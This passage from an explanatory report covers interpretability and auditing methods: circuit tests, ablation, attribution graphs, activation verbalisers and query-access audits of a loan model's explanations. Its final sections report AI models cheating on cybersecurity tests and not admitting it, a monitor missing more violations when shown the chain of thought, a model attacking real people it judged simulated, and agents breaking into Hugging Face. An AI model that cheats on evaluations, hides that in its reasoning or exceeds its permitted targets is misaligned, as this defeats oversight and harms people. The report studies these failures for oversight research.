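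The loan model with two redundant postcode units shows why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit with the affordability unit and the first postcode unit gives the refused applicant a score of 15, as the full model does. But if the examiner removes the first postcode unit from both, the circuit's score rises to 25 while the model's stays at 15. The circuit is incomplete because it leaves out the second postcode unit, which acts as a backup. Adding that unit makes the circuit complete, and both postcode units satisfy minimality because removing either one changes the score once the other is gone.

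The full test of completeness is rarely possible because it checks every subset of a circuit's parts, and a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Researchers instead search for the subsets most likely to reveal a difference, so a passing result applies only to the subsets they tried.

Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues used this approach early on, in their 2022 study of the name task. According to Redwood Research, they kept the circuit, replaced everything else with average activations, and checked that the behaviour survived and that the circuit included redundant parts with similar roles. A circuit for this task therefore has to include more than the heads that contribute most to the behaviour.

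Later removal experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how hard it is to say what share of the task the circuit's 26 heads perform. Keeping only those heads preserves 61% of the margin that is lost when every head is removed, but removing only those heads lowers the margin by 129% of that same amount. Both are reasonable measures of the circuit's contribution.

### The choice of ablation

The scores also depend on what the examiner puts in place of the removed parts. Suppose 30% of the bank's applicants live in listed districts. An applicant who earns 37, owes 15 and lives in an unlisted district has a score of 22 and gets a loan. Here are three common ways to ablate the postcode unit:

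| Replacement | Postcode activation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 22 | Lend |
| Average | 3 | 19 | Refuse |
| Random applicant | 10 in 30% of runs, otherwise 0 | 12 or 22 | Refuse in 30% of runs |

Setting the unit to zero makes it seem irrelevant to this applicant, while setting it to the average of 3 makes it seem decisive, although it never produces a 3 for anyone. Redwood Research favours values from random inputs because researchers usually claim that a part carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it. Random values remove the information and keep the activations realistic. Zeros and averages also remove variation that the model may depend on, which can change its performance for unrelated reasons.

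That argument is convincing for individual activations, but realistic values taken from many different inputs can still form a combination that never occurs naturally. The examiner should therefore state which replacement they used, and should further test any circuit that passes with only one of them. According to Shlegeris, causal scrubbing gave only "mediocre results" on the published circuit for the name task.

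*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers formal statistical tests of published circuits and reports that the Docstring circuit passes the minimality test. For two circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so they may include unnecessary connections. More consistent testing would help, since *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) finds that most interpretability studies still use ad hoc evaluations.

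### A direction that works without being used

Networks often spread a property over several units, so researchers patch directions as well as single activations. This creates a further way to go wrong. Suppose a version of the loan model has three units and ignores postcodes:

- The working unit computes income minus debt, and the model adds its activation to the score.
- The copy computes the same thing, but the model ignores it.
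- The dormant unit produces 0 for every ordinary applicant. If it ever produced anything else, the model would add twice that amount to the score.

The refused applicant's activations are 25, 25 and 0, and the reference applicant's are 40, 40 and 0. The examiner patches a direction that gives equal weight to the copy and the dormant unit. This raises the average of those two activations from 12.5 to the reference value of 20 and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so both activations rise by 7.5.

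| Patch | Working unit | Copy | Dormant unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Copy and dormant unit, each in full | 25 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Only the direction | 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 40 |

Patching the direction gives exactly the reference applicant's score without changing the unit the model normally uses. The patch instead relies on variation in a unit the model doesn't use to activate one that is normally inactive. The matching score therefore doesn't show that the examiner has found where the model stores affordability.

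In 2023, researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. They studied a layer between the heads that record the position of the repeated name and the heads that use it. Replacing this position information should push the model towards the wrong name. Copying all of the layer's activations had the opposite effect, raising the right name's margin by about 0.4. Copying a single direction, which they had found by optimizing for the expected effect, lowered the margin by about 1.3. About half of that direction lay in a part of the layer's activations that can't affect its output. Removing that half made the patch about 3.3 times weaker, as we would expect from the three-unit example.

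They then put a layer with random weights in the same place, searched again, and found a direction with an even larger effect, although a random layer can't have learned anything about names. An examiner can use both controls. If an effect disappears when the patch covers the whole layer, or if a random layer produces it as easily, the direction may not be part of the normal mechanism.

Whether to call this an illusion is a judgement call, as the researchers acknowledge. Patching worked as intended if the claim is that someone could control the model through this direction, since it changed the direction and correctly showed that the output depends on it. But the result doesn't support a claim that the model uses the direction to decide, because the dormant unit never activates in ordinary runs.

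The lens exchanges could have the same problem, since the lens picks directions that affect what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues' best evidence against this comes from representations they found without the lens. They averaged the model's activations for each intermediate concept over various prompts, then split the average into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but exchanging it redirected 61% of answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they exchanged the remainder while holding the readable part at its normal value, the remainder's rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the readable part. This makes an accidental pathway less likely, because the directions that mattered also appeared when the model processed the concept normally.

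### What an attribution graph leaves over

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model computed a particular output. Its nodes are features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, and its connections estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones. The graph therefore describes the features' reconstruction of the activations, and whatever the reconstruction misses is left unlabeled.

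Suppose a graph of the refused applicant's score of 15 looks like this:

15 = 22 (income after debt) − 6 (risky district) − 1 (remainder)

The remainder is small only because two larger errors nearly cancel. The true contributions are 25 and −10, so the graph leaves out 3 points of the first and −4 of the second, which is 40% of the postcode's effect. The examiner should therefore report the size of each reconstruction error as well as their net effect on the output. If the remainder can't be broken down, the examiner can't use the graph to claim that nothing else influenced the score.

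The connections usually come from treating the network as linear near one input, so, like gradients, they can miss an influence that only a larger change would reveal. A graph for one applicant is also weak evidence about how the model decides on the next.

To validate a graph, the examiner changes a feature and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Researchers have tested the well-known account that Claude models choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude was going to end the next line with "coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light" at every position in the text, the ending became "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore also influenced the word before it. This confirms one path in one couplet, but it doesn't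 measure how much of the computation remains unexplained.

### Turning activations into sentences

Other methods describe an activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the text must contain. They measure this as

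explained share = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

A text that explains 80% of the variance could still leave out what matters most. Gurnee and colleagues also split concepts such as sports and countries into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part made up 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A text could miss that small part entirely and still score above 0.8. The unexplained variance could also be harmless, and an examiner can't tell which from the score alone.

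A text can be false even if the activation can be reconstructed from it accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discourage this by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalizing departures from that style. The texts still contain false details. For example, if the input mentions a dynasty, the text may name a king who isn't in the input. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

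The researchers also test descriptions by editing them. In another couplet, the description of an activation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the edit works, it is causal evidence that the description captured something about the planned rhyme. It doesn't validate the description's other sentences, which the edit may not have changed.

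*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether activations give methods that describe them in words any information those methods wouldn't otherwise have. The concern applies here because the describing model first learns to summarize the text that led up to an activation. If a description of a loan file includes "risky district", the describing model may have inferred that from traces of the file rather than from anything the bank's model concluded. A useful control is to give another model the file without the activations and see whether it writes the same description.

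Descriptions are most useful when they suggest something the examiner can check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. For one prompt mentioning vodka, the descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian, so the mention of vodka wasn't the whole cause. The descriptions also led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English.

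Finding no suspicious description is much weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that their lens is enough for monitoring, because it names only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and well-practised behaviour can bypass what it reads. The part of the model's activations that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest directions in that part at every position in a wide band of layers, the model became almost unable to answer questions that needed an intermediate step, but most of its predictions of ordinary text stayed the same. A penalty for listed districts could work like the line breaks, changing the output while the lens shows only "income" and "debt".

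## What an examiner without full access can establish

An examiner needs the model itself to ablate a unit or read its activation. A bank may refuse to hand it over because the model is valuable or because it could reveal customers' data. The examiner may then have only *query access*, which means the examiner sends the bank an application file, real or invented, and the bank produces and returns both a decision and an explanation.

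The bank also has a reason to give a convenient explanation, since an applicant might use an honest one to contest the bank's refusal. Researchers have produced convincing explanations that hide a model's reliance on a protected feature such as gender.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the bank wouldn't need to falsify anything, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different changes per applicant that would have reversed the decision. They also trained two models on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even where they agreed, their SHAP explanations could be quite different. A bank chooses its model, its explanation method, the method's settings and often the reference applicants,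 and each choice can change the explanation.

### Testing the decisions instead

According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner with query access can test whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. The examiner can check whether a named factor was necessary or sufficient for a decision, and whether the explanation stays the same after a small change to the file. If the bank writes that the applicant would have got her loan with an income of 45, the examiner can submit her file with that income and see whether the model approves the loan.

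But an examiner who can do that can also change the postcode and look at the decision, without reading the bank's letter. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the explanations and test the decisions, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner has chosen. Some of these tests resemble explanation methods, but the examiner, not the bank, designs and runs them.

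This is good advice for questions about what the model decides. With query access alone, an examiner can find out whether another postcode would have changed a decision, how often that happens, and how approval rates differ between districts. The earlier check, which ran all 3,000 applications with all 200 districts, needs only query access.

Bordt and colleagues go further and call the explanations useless once an examiner has query access. That seems too strong, because some questions still need an explanation:

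- The applicant can't query the model. She has one letter, and the lending rule entitles her to accurate reasons. If examiners ignore the letters, nobody checks whether the reasons are true.
- Queries can't distinguish the bank's model from its rival's, which makes the same decisions in a different way.
- A model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to test. An explanation can suggest where to look, even if it comes from someone the examiner doesn't trust, because the examiner can check the suggestion.

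Direct tests can also mislead. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that measured differences between groups depend on the sample, so a bank that supplies the sample can make a biased model look fair. The bank could also answer the examiner's queries differently from real applications. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) uses a statistical consistency test to detect such dishonest answers. On a US census dataset, the test caught three kinds of dishonest answers 57%, 70% and 80% of the time when the answers changed just enough decisions to meet a common fairness standard.

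### How many cases an audit of explanations needs

An examiner who wants to check the letters needs to know how many to collect. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who can't choose the queries. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with the decision and explanation for each, much like a group of applicants who pool their letters.

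An explanation here is a simple rule that applies within a region around the applicant. The bank might tell the refused applicant, "We refuse anyone who earns between 38 and 42 and owes between 13 and 17." But the two-unit model refuses only the people in that region who live in a listed district. If 30% of them do, the rule is wrong for the other 70%. This share is the explanation's *local loss*. The auditor sets a limit on local loss, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what share of all explanations exceed it.

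To measure an explanation's local loss, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. How hard this is depends on the *locality* λ, the probability that a random applicant falls inside the smallest region. The bank could even draw a region that contains only the applicant herself. The rule would then be perfectly accurate, but she would learn nothing from it except that the bank had refused her.

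Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditing method can avoid this problem. For every method and almost any population of applicants, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases exceeds

n = c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of two tolerances, one for the estimated share and one for the limit. The proof uses c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8, and assumes both tolerances are below 1/48 and λ is very small. The number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

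Suppose both tolerances are 0.01. The estimated share may then be off by one percentage point, and the auditor may treat the 10% limit as anything from 9.9% to 10.1%. If the smallest region covers one applicant in a million, then

n = 1 / (2592 × 0.01 × 0.000001^0.92) ≈ 12,800

With 12,800 letters, a region of that size contains 0.013 other applicants on average, so the auditor has no comparable applicant for most of the letters.

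An audit can fail with fewer cases than that, and it may need far more to succeed. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing method that is guaranteed to work with enough data. For the same tolerances and an allowed failure rate of one third, their formula gives a requirement of about 140 trillion cases. If the auditor accepts an error of ten percentage points and any limit between 5% and 15%, the requirement is still 26 billion. The number actually needed could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

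A region defined by many features can easily cover only one applicant in a million. Suppose a region includes half of all applicants on each feature. With three unrelated features it covers one applicant in eight, and with 20 it covers about one in a million.

Accurate explanations may need even smaller regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset in which the points lie on three nested spheres and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to the other class. They prove that any straight-line explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. Here is what happens when we put those shares into the bound above:

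| Features | Largest share the region can cover | Cases up to which an audit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 340 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 8.4 million |
| 50 | 1 in 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The table is only a rough illustration. The proof of the bound uses rectangular regions with a single predicted decision, while the sphere example uses round regions with straight-line rules. The table still shows why Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who only pool their decisions and letters can't guarantee that a complex model's explanations are trustworthy.

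The bound applies to random samples, so an examiner who can choose the queries can do much better. To test the rule about incomes and debts, the examiner can invent 1,000 applicants inside the region and estimate the local loss to within about three percentage points, however small the region is. This works only if the bank states the region, which an ordinary refusal letter doesn't do, and if the invented applicants resemble the real people in it. SHAP explanations don't have a clear region, so neither the audit nor the bound applies to them.

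A rule can pass this test and still mislead. If the bank narrows the region to a range of home values found only in listed districts, the rule becomes accurate without mentioning postcodes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore describe a successful audit as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

### Choosing the most convenient explanation

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant would have got her loan if she had earned 45, owed 10 or lived in an unlisted district. All three explanations are true, so the bank can send her the one about income without mentioning her postcode.

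*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when choosing one counterfactual explanation over another counts as cherry-picking. A lender's procedure consists of a model, a method for finding counterfactuals and a rule for ranking them. An explanation is cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced one that ranks higher. In the paper's example, a lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have given her the one about gender.

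The same rule wouldn't help the refused applicant, because each of her three explanations changes one feature, and the bank can break the tie however it likes. Hinns and colleagues also show that a lender can choose the ranking rule after seeing the candidates. In another example, ranking by fewest changes selects an explanation that involves gender, but ranking by overall distance from the applicant's file narrowly selects one that doesn't. Both rules are standard, so an examiner who learns only the chosen one has no obvious reason to object.

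What the examiner can detect depends on how much of the procedure the bank reveals. A *random seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so running the program again with the same seed gives the same result.

| Access | What the examiner receives | What the examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated model, search method, ranking rule, code and seeds | Whether the stated procedure produces the explanation and ranks it first |
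| Partial procedural access | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanation is within the range the procedure might produce |
| Explanations only | The explanations and the files they refer to | Very little, unless the bank has committed to a simple type of model |

Hinns and colleagues tested full access on US census records. They simulated a provider that avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor reran the procedure and found better explanations that the provider should have reported. When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases but eight in the first 100. If 8% of cases would expose a provider, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of including none of them, and the auditor needs 36 cases for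 a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Detection is harder without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, varying the seeds for the model and the search. Each pair had one run with a ban on changing the sensitive features and one without. In 25 of the pairs, the explanations were better under the ban, changing fewer features on average, even though the ban removes options. The search program tries random changes and stops at the first one that works, so it often misses better explanations, and the ban can lead it to one by chance. An examiner who looks for unusually poor explanations may therefore find nothing suspicious.

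Hinns and colleagues prove that an examiner cannot detect cherry-picking if it has only the explanations and the bank accepts no limits on its model or method. Detection may become possible if the bank commits to a simple model. Suppose the bank says that its model is linear in income and gender, but according to its letters, a higher income would help women and hurt men. A linear model cannot do both, so either the letters or the bank's description of the model must be wrong.

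Even with full access, reproducing an explanation proves less than it seems to. Suppose a search gives an explanation that mentions the postcode in 80% of runs. A bank that tries 20 seeds has a probability of

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

of getting at least one explanation that doesn't. It can report that explanation along with its seed. The examiner then runs the code with the same seed and gets exactly the same explanation. This proves that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but not that it usually does, or that the bank disclosed the runs that mentioned the postcode.

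Hinns and colleagues recommend that lenders declare their seeds in advance or combine the results of several seeds under a fixed protocol. They also want industries to agree on standard procedures, so that lenders have fewer choices to exploit. An examiner who has the code can also run it with new seeds. In this example, five runs would have a more than 99.9% chance of revealing the postcode.

### Detecting a misleading surrogate

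A bank can offer a *surrogate* instead of explaining single decisions. A surrogate is a simple, readable model that imitates the real one, such as a short decision tree. The usual measure of its quality is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which both models make the same decision. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a misleading surrogate can still fit the model's decisions for people outside the group it was built to explain, so checking its fidelity on new applicants may not reveal that it is misleading.

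Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the surrogate approves equal numbers of each although the bank's model doesn't:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the bank's model | 60 | 40 |
| Approved by the surrogate | 50 | 50 |
| Bank's approvals that the surrogate also approves | 50 of 60 (83%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Bank's refusals that the surrogate approves | 0 of 40 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

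The surrogate agrees with the model in 180 of the 200 cases, a fidelity of 90%. But every error either wrongly refuses a man or wrongly approves a woman, which hides a gap of 20 percentage points.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for this pattern. The detector compares the groups on rates like those in the last two rows, combines the differences into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. It needs only the two models' decisions and each applicant's group.

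The difficulty is that honest surrogates also understate the gap. Suppose a surrogate wrongly reverses 10% of the approvals and 10% of the refusals in both groups. It then approves 58 men and 42 women, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. If the error rates are the same in both groups,

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (share of approvals reproduced − share of refusals reversed)

which here is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that some understatement is unavoidable when the bank's model treats the groups differently. A smaller gap in the surrogate therefore isn't proof of deceit, and the detector's threshold has to leave room for honest errors.

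A dishonest bank can use that room too. Shamsabadi and colleagues searched for surrogates that had high fidelity, hid as much of the gap as possible and still passed the detector. One of their models, trained on data about criminal reoffending, had a gap of 21.4 points between groups. A surrogate that showed no gap could pass with a threshold of 0.2, but with a threshold of 0.1 the smallest gap that could pass was 10.7 points, half the real one. The detector, which they describe as robust, is robust only if the threshold is strict. Its readings also varied between datasets and models, so a threshold that works for one bank may not work for another.

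The detector also needs the bank's real decisions for each group, and an examiner who has those can calculate the 20-point gap directly. The detector can help show that a surrogate was misleading, but the examiner doesn't need it to find the unequal treatment. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the decisions.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests a newer check called AXE, which scores explanations instead of surrogates. Each explanation named one feature as the most important. In every comparison, AXE gave correct explanations a higher average score than manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but because the scores were averaged over whole sets of explanations, it doesn't show that AXE can tell whether a particular applicant's letter is honest.

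### What further access would buy

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the examined model they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped more than seeing inside the model when the task was to estimate differences in treatment between groups. Seeing inside was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input, and access to the early layers helped most. Both tasks examined small classifiers, so the relative value of seeing inside may differ for large models.

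External examiners may get little access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of how autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

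Different kinds of further access would solve different problems for the bank's examiner.

**Weights.** An examiner who has the model's weights can run the model privately as often as necessary, ablate units, and compare the model with an earlier version if one is available. The examiner can also check whether the bank answered earlier queries honestly. But the bank could hand over a model other than the one it uses, so the examiner should rerun past applications and compare the results with the decisions that customers received.

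Training records show whether the training data included postcodes or something closely related, such as home values. According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner with the source code and data can also check how the bank implemented its explanation method and retrain the model with other settings to see how the results change. However, they argue that even with this access, the examiner can't single out one correct explanation.

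**Random seeds.** Fixing the random seeds makes an explanation reproducible, but the bank can still choose seeds that produce a convenient explanation unless someone else picks them or the bank declares them before it sees the application.

The bank could publish a cryptographic *commitment*, a short digital fingerprint of its model and code that would no longer match if the bank changed either. It could then use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that the committed program produced a particular decision and explanation from a particular file, without revealing the model's weights. If the examiner supplies the random seed after the bank has published its commitment, the bank can't search for a seed that gives the result it wants. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the program, so this is more practical for a small loan model than for a large language model.

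The proof would also cover only the procedure the bank declared. The bank could have tested a hundred procedures on old applications before committing to one that rarely mentions postcodes. Each letter would then come with a valid proof, but the refused applicant still wouldn't learn that she was turned down because of her address.

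## Combining the evidence and reporting what was not checked

Suppose the bank's letter, an attribution and a language model's notes all indicate that the postcode played no part in a refusal. How much more convincing this is than evidence from a single channel depends on whether the three channels tend to be wrong about the same cases.

### When agreement adds evidence

Take two checks that each miss 20% of mismatches between explanations and decision processes. If their errors are independent, the second check catches 80% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same cases, together they still miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. For anything in between,

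joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each check and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 12%, three times what an examiner who assumed independence would report.

Perfect agreement between two checks can even be a bad sign, because both may be missing the same mismatches. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are mismatched, and each check passes every sound explanation but misses 20 of the mismatched ones. If the errors are independent, the checks disagree on 32 explanations on average, and only four mismatches pass both. If both checks miss the same 20, they agree on all 1,000 explanations, and all 20 mismatches pass both.

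Checks share errors when they use the same source, judge or cases. For example, an attribution and a patching experiment will both assign the postcode zero influence if every reference applicant lives in a listed district. Reading the notes and changing the postcode in the file are a better pair. The notes may omit the postcode, and changing it may show no effect if two influences cancel, but there is little reason to expect both failures in the same file.

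A model's answers about its own behaviour and its chain of thought are more doubtful as independent checks. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. When asked, the models named their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, and their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about it. Since both texts come from the same model, the same training could lead both to omit the cheating. But the separate rates don't determine how often both omit it. If each did so in 60% of cases, both could do so in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them.

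The examiner can measure the overlap by training a copy of the model to use a known factor, as in the dry run for attributions, and counting the files on which both checks fail.

### Four tiers and four properties

Two channels may also agree while providing evidence for different claims. In November 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a way to keep such claims apart. They sort what an observer can see into four tiers, by distance from the model's computation:

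- Tier I is the internal computation, including activations and causal paths.
- Tier II is the raw chain of thought.
- Tier III is a processed version of it, such as a provider's summary.
- Tier IV is the explanation in a user interface or a report.

The bank's letter belongs to Tier IV. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users of its models normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, so they don't get Tier II.

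Li and colleagues then separate four properties:

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the observer see any reasoning? | The text is available |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation? | Activations encode its content, and that encoding affects the output |
| Mechanistic localizability | Does a compact part of the model control the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
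| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect the behaviour? | The monitor beats a baseline on new cases |

Their two case studies test whether evidence for one property carries over to another.

### A jury that accepted a wrong analysis

In the security study, three open models examined 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. Most of the detailed results concern the smallest, DeepSeek-14B. Li and colleagues fed the model's own text back into it and trained probes to detect from its activations whether the text included each of three steps: naming a vulnerability, tracing data through the code, and judging whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes' AUC, which measures how well they separated texts with a step from texts without it, ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

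Classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. The model was reading the text at the time, so its activations would contain the text's content however it had reached its answer. The software had also kept only the text after the chain of thought for 170 of the 200 outputs, so most of this evidence concerns the later explanation.

The researchers therefore also tried an ablation, replacing the activation along the direction of the vulnerability probe with its average and letting the model answer again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. Chance would produce a gap like that about one time in twenty. The software could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs, so it is unknown whether the verdict changed in the other 23. This is some evidence that the direction affects the answer, but it isn't strong, and it doesn't show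 that the direction controls only the step it is named after.

A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, its labels matched the human ones in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across all three models, it recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it instead labelled almost no analyses correct.

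In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a text could make a program reserve too little memory for it. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a text. The functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the first null character, so the reserved memory is enough. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, but two human experts rejected it.

All three votes came from OpenAI models, so their agreement may have added little. Li and colleagues also tried a jury with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This mixed jury separated correct analyses from the rest with 71% accuracy for DeepSeek-14B and 81% for QwQ-32B, compared with 66% and 74% for the OpenAI jury. This fits the idea that models from different developers share fewer errors. But the improvement was only three more cases for one model and four for the other, and Google's model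 gave usable votes on only about a quarter of the cases for one and a third for the other. A check that doesn't rely on reading the argument, such as running the claimed attack, would be more clearly independent.

Li and colleagues deliberately included extra cases that a monitor had got wrong, so the 42% does not estimate how the jury would do in ordinary use. The task was possible, since a second expert with the same material agreed moderately with the first, but the jury agreed only slightly with either expert. The jury therefore failed even though it had the relevant information, and its failure is not evidence about whether the chains of thought were faithful.

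### A monitor that needed only the answer

The other study used a hint test in which a professor endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose the hinted answer on 112 of 398 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. Li and colleagues gave a monitor 11 of the changed cases and 11 in which the hint had changed nothing, and the monitor classified all 22 correctly.

However, the monitor had the answer key. Every changed case ended in the hinted wrong answer and every unchanged case in the right one, so checking the final answers against the key, without reading the reasoning, would also get 22 out of 22. With only 22 cases, the monitor's true accuracy on cases of this kind could be as low as 85%.

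Li and colleagues used seven patching tests to look for a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour. Only a search over layers and text positions showed a larger effect in changed cases than in unchanged ones, and that difference disappeared when they patched the selected sites together and when they tested held-out cases. Their methods may have missed such a mechanism, so they don't conclude that none exists.

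The chain of thought mentioned the professor in 73% of the 30 cases with a clear label. Only nine of the 30 were changed cases, so at least 13 of the 21 unchanged ones must have mentioned him too. A mention doesn't show that the hint mattered, as with the user opinions that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

### Saying which links were tested

For claims about written reasoning, Li and colleagues propose a *licensing statement* that lists the property claimed, the tier and the material examined, and each link in the argument from the model to the monitor. Each link is either tested and supported, tested and unsupported, or assumed. A conclusion is "licensed" if all the links it needs are supported, "conditionally licensed" if some are assumed and none is unsupported, and "not licensed" if any is unsupported.

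They fill in a statement for an imagined university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor:

| Link | Status | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| From the computation to the chain of thought | Tested, unsupported | Not licensed: showing students the text as an account of how the model reached its answer |
| From the chain of thought to the answer | Assumed | Conditionally licensed: treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning |
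| From the text and answer to the monitor | Tested, supported | Licensed: flagging swayed answers in cases like those tested |

The "assumed" label is the most useful part, because it makes an untested step visible. In the last row, the monitor beat a 50% baseline, but so did the rule that ignores the reasoning, so "supported" doesn't mean that reading the chain of thought helped. The full template has a place for such comparisons but no entry for whether two checks share errors. An examiner who combines channels should add one.

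### A monitor that did worse with more to read

In a simulated security task, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitor records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports.

The source is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. According to Exame, the card doesn't state how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. The rise would be about six extra misses with 20 records and 160 with 500. A reader would also need the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags fewer records of every kind will miss more violations even if it has become no worse at telling violations from non-violations.

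The GPT-6.2 result may have occurred because the monitor accepted the violator's excuses, but this is only a guess. In another investigation, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 justified attacks by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A monitor that accepted such a conclusion would clear the attack.

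OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also warns of correlated failures, because models from one family may have similar blind spots. The restriction prevented AISI from checking for this by giving the same records to another developer's model.

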